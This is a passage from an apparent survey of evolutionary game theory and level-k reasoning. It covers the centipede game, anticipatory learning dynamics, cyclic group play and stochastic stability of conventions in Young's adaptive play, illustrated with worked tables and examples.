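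Their explanation requires fairly weak selection, though. Under strong selection, players who take one step earlier than the others keep winning until everyone takes immediately. In Lenaerts and colleagues' model, late taking can survive strong selection because the players reason and make mistakes. Both models fit the laboratory data on where games end, so it is hard to choose between the two explanations from those data.

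### Optimists, pessimists and non-reasoners

Lenaerts and colleagues assumed that everyone makes the same kinds of mistakes. Saponara, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains*, let reasoners who make different kinds of mistakes compete. An unbiased reasoner who makes a mistake is equally likely to choose any of the wrong actions. An optimistic one errs only towards later steps, and a pessimistic one only towards earlier steps. Each kind of reasoner comes in levels 1 to 5. The population of 100 can also include non-reasoners, who are the level 0 described above, and people who always take at their first opportunity, for a total of 17 strategies in the six-step game.

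With an error probability of 0.186 at each step, an unbiased first mover chooses as follows:

| Level | Choice without errors | Takes at 1 | Takes at 3 | Takes at 5 | Never takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6% | 6% | 81% | 6% |
| 2 | 5 | 11% | 11% | 67% | 11% |
| 3 | 3 | 15% | 58% | 15% | 12% |
| 4 | 3 | 19% | 51% | 19% | 12% |
| 5 | 1 | 46% | 22% | 20% | 13% |

A level-2 first mover aims for the same step as a level-1 first mover but misses it more often. The extra level of reasoning helps a level-2 player only when she moves second. A level-5 first mover has worked out the whole backward induction, but she takes on her first move less than half the time.

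The direction of an error matters because the payoffs grow so quickly. A level-1 first mover who should take at step 5 gets 6.4 if she does. If she takes at step 1 by mistake, she gets 0.4. If she passes instead, she gets 3.2 from an opponent who takes at step 6, and 25.6 from one who passes by mistake. Late errors are therefore cheap and occasionally very profitable. Averaged over both roles, the row player earns:

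| | Against a non-reasoner | Against an optimistic level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoner | 8.00 | 5.52 |
| Optimistic level 1 | 8.71 | 5.02 |
| Unbiased level 1 | 8.30 | 4.60 |

Against non-reasoners, an optimistic level-1 player does better than another non-reasoner does, because she takes just before they do. Against optimists, a non-reasoner does better than another optimist does, because she always waits for the optimist's mistakes. Saponara and colleagues find that the replicator equation leads to a stable mixture of about 60% optimists and 40% non-reasoners (the payoffs in the table give 58% and 42%). Unbiased level-1 players do worse than optimists against both groups.

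By the same calculation, optimists and non-reasoners both survive only if ε is between about 0.14 and a third. Below that range, optimists make too few mistakes for non-reasoners to exploit, and the optimists take over. Above it, an optimist does worse than a non-reasoner even against non-reasoners, and reasoning disappears.

In the finite population, however, optimistic level-1 players take over completely when β is 0.4 or more. Most of the difference from the stable mixture comes from the method, which assumes that each new strategy either takes over or disappears before the next arrives, and so can't represent a lasting mixture. Non-reasoners can easily enter a population of optimists, but strong selection holds their share near 40%, so they rarely replace the optimists entirely. The method therefore classifies the population as all optimists. The mixture is probably the better guide to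 a large population.

When ε is 0.062, people make fewer errors and reason more deeply. Under strong selection, more than 60% of the population are optimists of some level, and 60 to 68% are at level 2. Levels 1 and 3 are about equally common among the rest. Levels 4 and 5 disappear as selection gets stronger, although deeper reasoning has no cost in the model. People who always take immediately remain very rare at both error rates.

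### What the laboratory data can settle

The two values of ε come from two experiments with the six-step game. Saponara and colleagues chose the β and ε that minimised the difference between the predicted and observed distributions of endings, using a measure that is zero if they are identical. For Kawagoe and Takizawa's data from Japan, the best values were β = 0.063 and ε = 0.186, with a difference of 0.06. For the first round of McKelvey and Palfrey's experiment in the United States, they were β = 0.032 and ε = 0.062, and the fit was worse, with a difference of 0.16.

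Optimistic level-1 players make up about 51% of the stationary distribution at the values fitted to the Japanese data. They are still the most common strategy at the American values, but make up only about 18%. Saponara and colleagues note that Japanese participants also end centipede games later than Western ones in cross-cultural studies. But the experiments also differed in design, since the Japanese subjects played once and the Americans knew they would play ten rounds.

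The fitted ε absorbs whatever else a model leaves out, so it doesn't directly measure how often people make mistakes. Lenaerts and colleagues obtained 0.19 from McKelvey and Palfrey's four-step games, about three times what Saponara and colleagues obtained from the six-step games in the same study. The two models also define errors differently and start from different beliefs. Whether level 1 or level 2 is the main survivor therefore depends on a number that the data don't determine precisely. Both results still favour shallow reasoning. By the usual count, with random play as level 0, these survivors would be levels 2 and 3.

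Saponara and colleagues are cautious about calling the bias wishful thinking, since a taste for risk could produce the same choices. In their model, players all start from the same beliefs, keep them fixed, and always assume that opponents reason less deeply than they do.

### When correct reasoning doesn't pay

Reasoning can also make a player lose even when she makes no mistakes. *The Survival Value of Assuming Others to be Rational* (Stennek, 2000) lets evolution select among procedures for choosing actions. Rationality, and knowledge of others' rationality, survive only if the procedure follows the "attraction principle", which requires a player who rules out a strictly dominated action to transfer its probability only to the actions that dominate it.

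Suppose that, against the current population, action A yields 2, B yields 3 and C yields 0, and that B dominates A. A naive player who chooses each action a third of the time averages 1.67. A player who rules out A and splits evenly between B and C averages only 1.5, because she chooses C more often. If she instead gives all of A's probability to B, she averages 2. Ruling out a bad action can therefore raise or lower a player's payoff, depending on what she does instead.

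Assuming that others are rational is even more damaging in the centipede game. A player who makes this assumption ends the game at her first opportunity and earns an average of 0.6 against non-reasoners, who earn 8 against each other.

Deeper players also lose accuracy in Devaine and colleagues' repeated games, where they have more possible opponents to tell apart. Even so, in hide and seek a level-2 player predicts a level-1 opponent very well, while the level-1 player is almost always wrong about the level-2 player. Two players of the same level predict each other no better than chance.

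In the coordination game, the shallower player isn't fooled. Level-1 and level-2 partners predict each other correctly. Two level-3 players also coordinate well. Neither can believe that her partner is as deep as she is, but one decides that her partner is level 1 and the other that hers is level 2, so they behave like partners of different depths. In hide and seek, by contrast, each of two equally deep players almost always concludes that the other is exactly one level below her.

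Devaine and colleagues conclude that limited depth of reasoning can be explained without a biological cost. But the loss of accuracy did not limit depth by itself, because depth stopped increasing only when there were enough coordination games.

### How much depends on the centipede game

Optimism is advantageous largely because the pot doubles. When Lenaerts and colleagues tried a centipede game in which the pot stays the same size and only the split changes, the optimism disappeared, and the most common players were those who did no reasoning and took as early as possible. The advantage also depends on the length of the game. In a four-step game, Saponara and colleagues found almost no difference between optimists, pessimists and unbiased reasoners for ε between 0 and the level at which reasoning stops being beneficial. In a six-step game, more than half of the population were optimists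 when ε was between 0.11 and 0.2. In an eight-step game, this was true for ε between 0.05 and 0.2.

Even the effect of errors on depth depends on the game. Suppose that players in the stag hunt and hawk-dove start from a random opponent and pick the wrong action with probability 0.186 at each step of reasoning. The probability that a level-k player ends up with the action that error-free reasoning would give is then

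(1 + 0.628ᵏ)/2,

which is 81% at level 1, 70% at level 2, 62% at level 3 and 58% at level 4. Very deep reasoners thus behave almost like level 0.

Reasoning errors limit depth only where they lower a player's payoff. In the stag hunt, they favour level 1. If everyone is at level 1, 19% of people hunt stag by mistake, and hunting hare is still much the better choice. A level-1 player earns 2.58 on average and a level-2 player 2.32, because level 2 hunts stag more often. In hawk-dove, errors don't limit depth, because hawk and dove earn the same once a third of all actions are hawk. A player who confuses them then loses nothing, so deep and shallow players can coexist as before.

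Other kinds of limited thinking can also survive in the centipede game. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) considers players who group several of an opponent's decisions together and expect the same average behaviour at each one. If the opponent passes twice and then takes at step 6, such a player expects a one-in-three chance of taking at each of the opponent's decisions, so she keeps passing, even at step 5. Neither these players nor rational ones are evolutionarily stable against the other, so the two can coexist.

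Reasoning about others can have different effects in other games. In the prisoner's dilemma, Devaine and colleagues' players defect at every level, because defecting is better whatever they predict the other player will do. In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025) simulated a player that works out whether others are like itself and cooperates with those that are. This player led cooperation to emerge in their evolutionary simulations.

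## Cycles, convergence and stalemate when players anticipate each other

In the second way of joining levels to evolution, the levels stay fixed and the population's current play, s, takes the place of the level-0 player. Level 1 chooses BR(s), the best reply to s. Level 2 chooses BR(BR(s)), the best reply to what level-1 players are about to do, and so on.

Nax and Newton (2022), in *Deep and shallow thinking in the long run*, interpret this rule in two ways. Either the same people play for a long time and reason afresh in each period, or new people arrive in each period, look at what their predecessors did, play once and leave.

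In matching pennies, play need not settle down even if players think a step further. Alice and Bob each show heads or tails, and Alice wins a dollar from Bob if the coins match and loses a dollar to him if they don't. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random. Suppose both are level 1 and both showed heads last time. Alice stays with heads and Bob switches to tails. Next Alice switches to tails, then Bob goes back to heads, and so on, so they win alternate rounds.

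If both are level 2 and have just played heads, Alice expects Bob to switch to tails and plays tails, while Bob expects Alice to stay with heads and also plays tails. The coins match again, and whoever wins the first round wins every later one. A level-2 Alice also beats a level-1 Bob in every round after the first. The players in these pairings never settle on fixed choices.

### Damping the circle

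Gradual adjustment gives a different result. Take two large populations, one of Alices and one of Bobs, and let x and y be the shares of each that play heads. Under the replicator equation,

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4y − 2) and dy/dt = −y(1 − y)(4x − 2).

The product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) never changes, so the populations circle around the equilibrium forever. In the one-population version of hawk-dove, an increase in hawks makes being a hawk less attractive, which pulls the population back. Here, the number of Alices who play heads doesn't affect what an Alice earns from heads. Toonsi and Shamma (2026), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, show that near any equilibrium in which separate players mix all their actions, the growth rates of small disturbances under the replicator equation add up to zero, so they can't all be negative.

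Now suppose that people respond to the payoffs they expect a little later. Let X = x − ½ and Y = y − ½ measure how far the populations are from equilibrium. Close to it, the replicator equation becomes

dX/dt = cY and dY/dt = −cX,

which is a rotation of speed c (c is 1 when the stake is a dollar). If everyone extrapolates the current trend over a forecast horizon g, then Y + g dY/dt replaces Y, and X + g dX/dt replaces X:

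dX/dt = c(Y + g dY/dt) and dY/dt = −c(X + g dX/dt).

Substituting each equation into the other gives

(1 + g²c²) dX/dt = cY − gc²X and (1 + g²c²) dY/dt = −cX − gc²Y.

The terms in cY and −cX only turn the population around the equilibrium. The other two pull it inwards, so the distance from equilibrium shrinks at the rate

g c² / (1 + g² c²).

With c = 1 and g = 0.5, the damping rate is 0.4, and only about 4% of the original distance is left after one full circle. With g = 0.1, about 53% is left. Forecasting damps the cycle because the trend in a payoff runs a quarter of a circle ahead of the payoff, so a response to the trend points towards the centre. The damping rate rises with the forecast horizon g until it peaks at c/2, when g = 1/c, and then falls.

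A level-2 player assumes that the others will respond to current payoffs, so she expects Y to change at the rate −cX instead of extrapolating the trend. The damping rate is then gc². If everyone is level 3 and expects the others to be level 2, the damping rate is still gc², but the rotation is slower. If gc is below 1, the motion approaches that of players who extrapolate the true trend as the level rises further. When g is small, nearly all of the damping comes from the first step of anticipation.

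### Selten's anticipatory learning

Selten's *Anticipatory Learning in Two-Person Games* (1991) adds one step of anticipation to a simple learning process. Two populations play each other in separate periods, and everyone knows both payoff tables. Without anticipation, players raise or lower the probability of each action according to how it would have done against last period's play, and equilibria in which players randomize between actions are unstable. With anticipation, players predict how the other side will adjust by this rule and respond to that prediction, but they don't consider that the other side may be anticipating too.

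Suppose play in matching pennies is near the equilibrium and the adjustment in each period is c = 0.1. The simple process multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √(1 + c²) every period, so the distance grows by 0.5%. The anticipatory process multiplies it by √(1 − c² + c⁴), so the distance shrinks by 0.5%. If c were above 1, the distance would grow under both processes, which is why Selten's results are about slow adjustment.

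Anticipation doesn't stabilise every game. Selten's test for whether it does splits each payoff into an effect of the row, an effect of the column and an interaction between the two. Roughly, to pass the test, the interactions in the two players' payoffs must tend to have opposite signs. They are exactly opposite in matching pennies, and all zero-sum games pass, as do all two-by-two games without an equilibrium in pure strategies. In the stag hunt the interactions are the same for both players, and the mixed equilibrium stays unstable. Selten also found that adding anticipations of anticipations leaves the test unchanged for equilibria that use every action.

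In 1974, Vincent Crawford drew attention to learning processes that fail to reach mixed equilibria. Conlisk's *Adaptation in games* (1993) offered two solutions to this "Crawford puzzle", and a companion paper, *Adaptive tactics in games*, offered further solutions. Nax and Newton include both papers and Selten's model in the work on how level-2 players can overcome the problem.

Tang (1996) tested Selten's theory in an experiment on three games with three actions per player. Play followed a smoother path, and stayed closer to its session average, in the game that is stable by Selten's test than in the one that is unstable. But play did not reach any of the Nash equilibria. In a separate analysis of individual choices, plain best replies to past play explained more than anticipatory replies did, though the share explained by anticipatory replies was not negligible. The theory thus seems better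 at predicting which games will have steadier play than at predicting where play will end up.

### What forecasting can't do

Selten's players need to know their opponents' payoffs. In 2006, Arslan and Shamma showed that players can forecast without this knowledge. In their version of the replicator equation, each player keeps a running average of what every action earns and treats the gap between an action's current payoff and its average as the trend. These players don't need to reason about what others are thinking, so convergence to a mixed equilibrium is poor evidence that people reason at level 2.

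Toonsi and Shamma prove that for almost any game with an isolated equilibrium in which every player plays each of their actions with positive probability, some rule that remembers and processes past payoffs will lead play to the equilibrium if it starts nearby. The same rule still works if the payoffs change slightly.

However, no rule works for all games. Two four-player games can have the same payoff tables and mixed equilibrium but differ in whose actions affect whom. In one, player 1's payoff depends on player 2, player 2's on player 3, player 3's on player 4 and player 4's on player 1. In the other, players 1 and 4 face each other, and so do players 2 and 3. Any set of learning rules that is stable at the equilibrium in one game is unstable there in the other.

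Some mixed equilibria also require strange learning rules. Toonsi and Shamma show that these equilibria are stable only if the part of the rule that processes past payoffs is itself unstable. A player using such a rule could keep drifting away from a best reply even if her payoffs stopped changing, whereas a sensible learner should end up with one.

Abdelraouf, Gupta and Shamma (2026), in *Stabilization Limits of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics*, rule out such unstable parts and prove that many mixed equilibria then cannot be stabilized. If a small disturbance grows without rotating under the plain replicator equation, no forecast in their class can remove it. This happens at the mixed equilibrium of the stag hunt, where a disturbance grows at the rate 0.75 without rotating.

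A bad forecast can also keep play from settling. If the correction a player adds is out of step with payoffs by more than a quarter of a cycle at some frequency, there is a three-action game in which the plain replicator equation settles and the corrected one does not. Abdelraouf and colleagues found a rule, in which old payoffs fade from memory, that can settle somewhere in any smooth game. But it generally settles at a logit equilibrium, where people make errors and anticipate one another's errors, and moving that equilibrium closer to a Nash equilibrium can make it unstable again.

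### Expecting too much of others

Anticipation can prevent convergence to equilibrium in a game that would otherwise converge. In hawk-dove, for example, level-2 revisers keep playing hawk while level-1 revisers switch to dove. If half the players start as hawks, the hawk share still falls to one third when the share α of revisers who are level 2 is below one third. When α is larger, the hawk share ends at α.

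Level-2 players then do badly. If half of the revisers are level 2, the hawk share stays at a half, where hawks earn 0 and doves earn 0.5. Selection among levels would reduce the share of level-2 players until the hawk share fell to one third. Forecasting helps in matching pennies because players there anticipate only a small change in what others do, whereas these level-2 players expect everyone to switch at once.

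Coordination games can get stuck in a simpler way, as Nax and Newton show with two players. Suppose Alice hunts stag, Bob hunts hare, and both are level 2. Alice expects Bob to respond to her current action by hunting stag, so she keeps hunting stag. Bob expects Alice to switch to hare, so he keeps hunting hare. Alice earns nothing every period. Neither player changes, because each is best-responding to their belief about the other, although that belief is always wrong.

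One level-1 player is enough to end the stalemate. She responds to the other player's current action, and the level-2 player, who expects her to do so, stays put.

| | Bob is level 1 | Bob is level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice is level 1** | They match once only one of them moves | Both hunt hare |
| **Alice is level 2** | Both hunt stag | Alice hunts stag and Bob hare for ever |

The level-2 player therefore decides which equilibrium the pair reaches, much as a player who can't adapt gains from opponents who can. Two level-1 players who move at the same time may swap actions and fail to match again. But if each has an even chance of reconsidering in any period, there is a one-half chance that exactly one of them moves, and then they match. Nax and Newton assume that players reconsider independently, so simultaneous moves don't explain the level-2 stalemate.

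With two players and two actions, every even level behaves like level 2 here and every odd level like level 1, so deeper reasoning does not solve the problem.

More players can make the stalemate harder to break. In a ring of six level-2 people, where stag hunters alternate with hare hunters and each person hunts with both neighbours, everyone expects both neighbours to switch to her own choice, so nobody switches. If one hare hunter is level 1 instead, he switches to stag, but nobody else switches. If one stag hunter is level 1 instead, she switches to hare. The other two stag hunters then expect only one of their neighbours to hunt stag, so they switch to hare as well. The stalemate can't arise in a large population where everyone faces the same mix, because all level-1 players would make the same move and level-2 players would make it with them. Rare mistakes also eventually break the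 stalemate.

### Groups that circle together

Some groups of real people neither settle nor get stuck. In *Cyclic game dynamics driven by iterated reasoning*, Frey and Goldstone (2012) studied a game in which each player picks one of 24 numbers arranged in a circle and scores a point for every other player whose number is one lower, with 1 beating 24. It is a large version of rock-paper-scissors, except that nobody loses a point when somebody else scores. In groups of the sizes they used, the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose at random.

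The 123 subjects, psychology students at Indiana University, played in 22 groups of 2 to 10. Each group played 200 rounds, with six seconds for each choice, and saw everyone's choices and earnings after every round. The students earned 10 cents a point in 20 randomly chosen rounds. In some groups the rule was reversed, so players scored by being one lower.

The members of a group clustered around the same part of the circle and moved around it together, by an average of 4.7 numbers per round. They also earned more than they would have by playing randomly. In a group of six, random players average about 0.2 points each per round. If three players choose one number and three choose the next, the average is 1.5. If everyone chose the same number, nobody would score, so a player gains by going one step further than the others.

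That may be why the groups sped up, by about 1.7 numbers over the 200 rounds. But this varied a lot, and almost half of the changes in individual speed were slowdowns. One group settled at 12 numbers per round, and another kept accelerating until it was effectively going backwards.

Frey and Goldstone assume that a player who takes no steps of reasoning repeats her last choice, and they count two numbers for each step. The average hop of 4.7 numbers then equals 2.35 steps, which is within the usual range. But if level 1 picks the number just above the group's current one, and level 2 the number above that, each level adds one number, and the same average would mean level 4 or 5. The hops show that players look past the obvious reply, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how deeply players reason.

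In a later experiment, reported in *Cognitive mechanisms for human flocking dynamics*, Frey and Goldstone (2015) had 83 people play the game in 28 groups. They played 100 rounds with the original scoring and 100 in which a player lost a point whenever someone scored off her. The average hop was 2.2, smaller than in the earlier experiment and close to level 2 if each level adds one number. Group members' choices and hop sizes became more similar over time, but less so when one player's gain was another's loss.

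They also tested a "runway" game without the circle, in which players may choose any number and again score by being exactly one above someone else. Groups climbed through the whole numbers together, with a median hop of 3. The game has no equilibrium unless players can also choose an option that guarantees zero. Adding that option made no visible difference, and people chose it on purpose in fewer than 1% of rounds. Hops were larger in bigger groups and when points were worth more.

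Frey and Goldstone argue that depth in these games is a group norm. People made hops similar in size to those of their groupmates, and differences within groups shrank with time. The pattern vanished when the researchers shuffled people into imaginary groups, and it was absent in the version where players lost points. This fits the view that a person's level depends on what she expects of others, but it raises doubts about whether players worked through the levels. Some groups made hops equivalent to ten levels, and people took no longer over large hops than over small ones. They may have learned to add a number such as three to the last number, while thinking of the others as people who reason about reasoning.

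These circles are consistent with Selten's result, which concerns slow adjustment. Frey and Goldstone's players could move to an entirely new number each round, and each step of anticipation took them further around the circle instead of closer to its centre.

### Sellers who reason in levels

Price competition can also become unstable, and the buyers' behaviour matters as much as the sellers' levels. *Degrees of Rationality in Agent-Based Retail Markets* (Methenitis, Kaisers and La Poutré, 2019) models sellers of identical goods who reason in levels, and buyers who choose among them by the logit rule, with price as a negative payoff. The parameter τ, the inverse of the rule's precision, measures how careless the buyers are. Nearly all of them find the cheapest offer when τ is close to zero, as a shopping program might, and they choose almost at random when it is large.

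Methenitis and colleagues prove that when a rival's price is fixed and above the seller's cost, the seller's price is lowest at some τ above zero, meaning that buyers are somewhat careless about price. Suppose a seller has a cost of 0.2 per item and her rival always charges 0.6. If τ is 0.001, a tiny discount wins her almost the whole market, so she charges about 0.59. If τ is 0.05, she needs a larger discount to attract buyers and charges about 0.52. If τ is 1, buyers are so careless that discounts are pointless, and she charges about 1.58.

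They then let the share of sellers at each level change according to the replicator equation. If each seller believes that all rivals are exactly one level below her, the highest level takes over, as in the traveller's dilemma. In a second version, each seller knows the current shares of all the levels below hers and treats everyone else as an unknown rival who charges 1. Sellers at level 0 always charge 0.9, the levels go up to 9, and in each step 1% of sellers change level at random.

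When buyers are almost perfectly rational, with τ about 0.002, the market never settles. The top level spreads until the lower levels make up only about a fifth of the sellers. Its members then expect most rivals to charge 1, so they raise their prices above 0.9. The level-0 sellers are now relatively cheap and become more common, the others cut their prices to compete, and the cycle repeats. With τ about 0.2, the shares and prices settle after about 3,000 steps, and buyers pay less on average than at any other value of τ. At τ = 1, every seller above level 0 charges more than 1.

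The price spikes depend on how careful buyers are and on a mistake in the sellers' beliefs. Top-level sellers treat everyone at their own level as an outsider with a price of 1, even when such sellers make up most of the market. A higher outside price would make the spikes larger.

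## How level-k players who sample past play alter the selected equilibrium

When players never make mistakes, a population that reaches one of the stag hunt's two pure equilibria stays there. Occasional mistakes can move it back and forth between them, and in the long run it may spend nearly all its time at one of them. Deeper reasoning can change which one, but only if the two sides of the game know different amounts about past play.

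### Adaptive play

*The Evolution of Conventions* (Young 1993) set out the standard model, adaptive play. Two populations, A and B, each have a fixed role in the game, and in every period one randomly chosen member of each population plays. Each player sees a random sample from the record of the other population's most recent actions. She plays a best reply to the mix of actions in her sample, which makes her level 1 in a hierarchy that starts from past play. With a small probability ε, she does something else, by mistake or to experiment.

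Suppose for now that ε is zero. If the record of a stag hunt contains only hare choices, every sample does too, so everyone keeps hunting hare. Such a state is a convention, which *The Economics of Convention* (Young, 1996) describes as behaviour that is "customary, expected and self-enforcing".

Seeing only part of the record of past play helps players reach a convention. *Nash equilibrium selection by convention* (Bokrantz, 2010) explains why with a game in which two people earn something only if exactly one of them yields. Suppose that in every past period they either both yielded or both refused. If each sees the whole record, both have the same evidence and make the same choice, so they keep failing forever. If they see different samples, they will sometimes make different choices by chance, and a convention can form.

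### Counting mistakes

Suppose that players in the stag hunt sample 10 of the last 40 plays and that everyone has been hunting stag. Three A players then hunt hare by mistake. A B player whose sample includes all three expects to earn 2.8 from hunting stag, so she hunts hare, which pays 3. After only two mistakes, she would have expected at least 3.2 from stag and kept hunting it. If the next ten B players happen to draw samples with all three mistakes, an A player may see ten hares in her sample and hunt hare as well. The population can then reach the hare convention without any more mistakes.

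Leaving the hare convention is much harder, because a player needs at least eight stag hunters in her sample before she switches. If ε is 1%, the chance that one population makes three mistakes in a row is one in a million, while the chance of eight in a row is one in 10¹⁶.

The gap widens as ε shrinks, so the population spends a growing share of its time hunting hare. A state is stochastically stable if its long-run share of the time does not fall to zero as ε approaches zero. Only the hare convention is stochastically stable here. It is also the risk-dominant equilibrium, and Young proved that adaptive play always selects that equilibrium in two-action coordination games if both populations have the same sample size.

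Comparing conventions in pairs is not enough when there are three or more. Young (1996), in *Social Coordination and Social Change*, uses the example of property rights in marriage. If the spouses agree that one of them owns everything, the owner gets 5 and the other gets 1. If they agree on joint ownership, each gets 3, and if they disagree, they get nothing. When husbands own everything, a wife will claim sole ownership if she thinks more than one sixth of men would accept it, and she will propose joint ownership if she thinks more than a quarter would accept that. Under joint ownership, a spouse will claim sole ownership if he or she thinks more than three eighths of the other side would accept it.

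Young's method adds up the mistakes needed to lead the population from all the other conventions to a given one, and the convention with the smallest total is stochastically stable. For joint ownership, the cheapest way is to go from one kind of sole ownership to the other and from there to joint ownership, which takes 1/6 + 1/4, or about 0.42. For either kind of sole ownership the total is 1/6 + 3/8, or about 0.54. Joint ownership therefore wins. Extreme conventions are fragile because they leave one group so dissatisfied that a few mistakes by the other side are enough to make it try something else. (In this version, everyone sees all of last period's play instead of a sample.)

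Which equilibrium is selected depends on how players sample past play. Bokrantz describes a variant by Hurkens in which a sample can include the same past play several times. One mistake can then fill a whole sample, so a single mistake is enough to leave either stag hunt convention, and both conventions remain stochastically stable.

### Where levels enter

Khan and Peeters added levels of reasoning to Young's model of adaptive play in *Cognitive hierarchies in adaptive play* (2012; journal version 2014). They took the idea from Nagel's repeated guessing games. In their model, each player's level is fixed.

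A level-2 player believes that her rival is level 1, and so expects him to respond to her own population's past play. She therefore samples that play, works out his best reply to the sample, and plays her own best reply to that, which requires knowing his payoffs. A level-3 player expects a level-2 rival, who will sample his own population's past play, so she samples it too. Odd-level players thus sample the rival population's past play, and even-level players sample their own population's. Khan and Peeters assume that if a population contains a level-k player, it also contains every level from 1 to k − 1.

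Their first result describes where play settles if nobody makes mistakes. A pair of action sets, one for each population, is closed if every best reply to any belief that the other population plays only actions in its set lies in the player's own set. The pair is minimal if it contains no smaller closed pair. Minimal closed pairs are usually called "minimal curb sets", where "curb" is short for "closed under rational behaviour". In the stag hunt, both players hunting stag is one minimal closed pair and both hunting hare is another. Matching pennies has only one, which includes all the actions.

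Young showed that level-1 players end up in a minimal closed set if the record is long enough and the samples are small enough relative to it. Adding higher-level players doesn't change this. There is always some chance that only level-1 players will play for a stretch long enough to bring the population into such a set. Once it is there, a level-2 player expects her rival's reply to lie in the set, so her own best reply lies in it too, and the same is true at every higher level.

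But they can change what happens inside the set. *Stochastic Stability and Equilibrium Selection in Games* (Matros, 2001), which includes an early version of *Clever agents in adaptive learning* (2003), studies matching pennies when each player samples one of the last two plays. Only population A, which wins when the coins match, has level-2 players. If the last two A players made the same choice, a level-2 player knows what her rival will do and wins, but if they made different choices, she breaks even on average.

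With a stake of one dollar, the first level-2 player in the population wins about 67 cents a round on average. If half of population A is level 2, each of them wins about 45 cents, each level-1 member of A loses about 7 cents, and each member of B loses about 19 cents. Level-2 players therefore hurt the level-1 members of their own population as well as their opponents, and they earn less as they become more common.

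### Dividing twelve coins

The Nash demand game shows most clearly how players' levels affect which convention wins. Two players each demand part of a pie. If the demands add up to no more than the whole pie, both get what they asked for, and otherwise neither gets anything. Young studied this game with level-1 players. *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model* (Sáez-Martí and Weibull, 1999) added some level-2 players, called clever, to one side.

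Suppose the pie is 12 coins, players demand whole coins, and each player's payoff is the number of coins she gets. The record covers the last 800 bargains. A players sample a quarter of it (200 bargains) and B players sample an eighth (100). Any split that uses all 12 coins can be a convention.

Suppose the convention gives A 8 coins and B 4, and a share p of the bargains in an A player's sample have B mistakenly demanding 5. If she keeps demanding 8, she expects 8(1 − p), while demanding 7 is safe. She lowers her demand once p reaches one eighth, which is 25 of the 200 bargains she samples. A B player who sees A players demanding 9 can keep demanding 4 or settle for a safe 3, so she lowers her demand once they make up a quarter of her sample. That is also 25 bargains, since she samples only 100.

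| Split (A–B) | B's mistakes before A gives way | A's mistakes before B gives way | B's mistakes before a level-2 B player demands more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–7 | 40 | 15 | 20 |
| 6–6 | 34 | 17 | 17 |
| 7–5 | 29 | 20 | 15 |
| 8–4 | 25 | 25 | 13 |
| 9–3 | 23 | 34 | 12 |

If everyone is level 1, only the first two columns of mistakes matter, and a convention is as fragile as the smaller of the two numbers. The 8–4 split takes 25 mistakes to upset, more than any other. The cheapest ways out of the other conventions also eventually lead to it, so it is the stochastically stable one. (Players may also ask for too little by mistake, which tempts their rivals to demand nearly everything. For the splits in the table, this always takes more mistakes than the cheaper of the two routes.)

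The general rule follows from the same comparison. Let a and b be the proportions of the record that A and B players sample, and let x be A's share of the pie. The number of mistakes that makes A give way is proportional to a/x, and the number that makes B give way is proportional to b/(1 − x). The two are equal when

x = a/(a + b),

which is 2/3 for samples of 1/4 and 1/8. A larger sample gives a side more bargaining power because it dilutes the other side's mistakes. If the players value their shares according to functions u and v that rise ever more slowly, and the coins are very small, Young's outcome is the split that maximises

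u(x)ᵃ v(1 − x)ᵇ.

When a and b are equal, this is the standard Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two payoffs.

Suppose some B players are level 2. Such a player samples 100 of her own population's demands and asks what a level-1 A player would do if he saw them. At the 8–4 split, 13 mistaken demands for 5 make up more than an eighth of her sample, so she expects her rival to drop to 7 and demands 5 herself. A level-1 A player would not actually give way yet, because his own sample is larger and 13 demands are only 6.5% of it. But each time a level-2 player demands 5, she adds another such demand to the record, and once there are 25, A players do give way.

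The 8–4 convention now takes only 13 mistakes to upset instead of 25. The equal split, which takes 17, is now the hardest to upset. Even a few level-2 players on the side with the smaller sample remove that side's disadvantage completely.

Level-2 players on the side with the larger sample make no difference. At the 8–4 split, a level-2 A player must see 50 demands for 9 in her sample of 200 before she expects B to give way, but B players give way after seeing 25. If both sides have level-2 players, the smaller sample determines how easily each side's convention breaks down, and the coins are again split equally. Sáez-Martí and Weibull find that the Nash solution remains the only long-run outcome when the two samples are the same size.

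### Other games and deeper levels

Matros extended this last finding from bargaining to nearly all finite two-player games. If both populations draw samples of the same size and only some players in one population are level 2, adaptive play selects the same minimal closed sets as it would without level-2 players. Khan and Peeters also allowed for unequal sample sizes, levels above 2, and players of level 2 or higher in both populations.

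| Who has players above level 1 | Selection is the same as if everyone were level 1 and |
|---|---|
| Only the population with the larger sample | the sample sizes were unchanged |
| Only the population with the smaller sample | both populations had the smaller sample |
| Both populations | both populations had the same sample size |

Levels above 2 do not change these results. A level-3 A player at the 8–4 split samples 200 of B's demands, as a level-1 A player does. If 25 of them are for 5 coins, she reasons that a level-1 A player would drop to 7, that a level-2 B player would therefore demand 5, and that she should drop to 7. She needs the same evidence as a level-1 player to make the same decision. Likewise, a level-4 player needs the same evidence as a level-2 player. No one leaves a closed set unless she expects her rival to leave it, and this chain of expectations always starts with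 a level-1 player who has seen enough mistakes.

The results hold for any positive share of level-2 players, but only in the limit as ε goes to zero. In the bargaining example, 13 mistakes alone do not move A players, who need to see 25 demands for 5, so level-2 players have to supply the other 12. If level-2 players make up 1% of population B and ε is also 1%, this is no more likely than 12 further mistakes. A very small share of level-2 players therefore matters only when mistakes are much rarer than level-2 players, and the population may then take an extremely long time to leave any convention.

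Selection among levels would not favor level-2 players for improving their population's position. Once a bargaining convention is in place, everyone in population B demands the same number of coins and earns the same, so level-1 players benefit from having level-2 players in their population as much as the level-2 players do.

### When deeper thinking hurts

A smaller sample is not always a disadvantage, so removing its effect can also make a population worse off. Khan and Peeters show this with a coordination game that they take from Young. Each cell gives the row player's payoff and then the column player's:

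| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 9, 10 |

Suppose that row players sample 100 past plays and column players sample 200. If everybody is level 1, it takes 53 mistakes to upset the convention of up and left, because a row player switches to down when she sees 53 column players choose right. It takes only 48 to upset the convention of down and right. The row players' small sample makes them quick to abandon down and right, which they like less, so they end up with 10 each.

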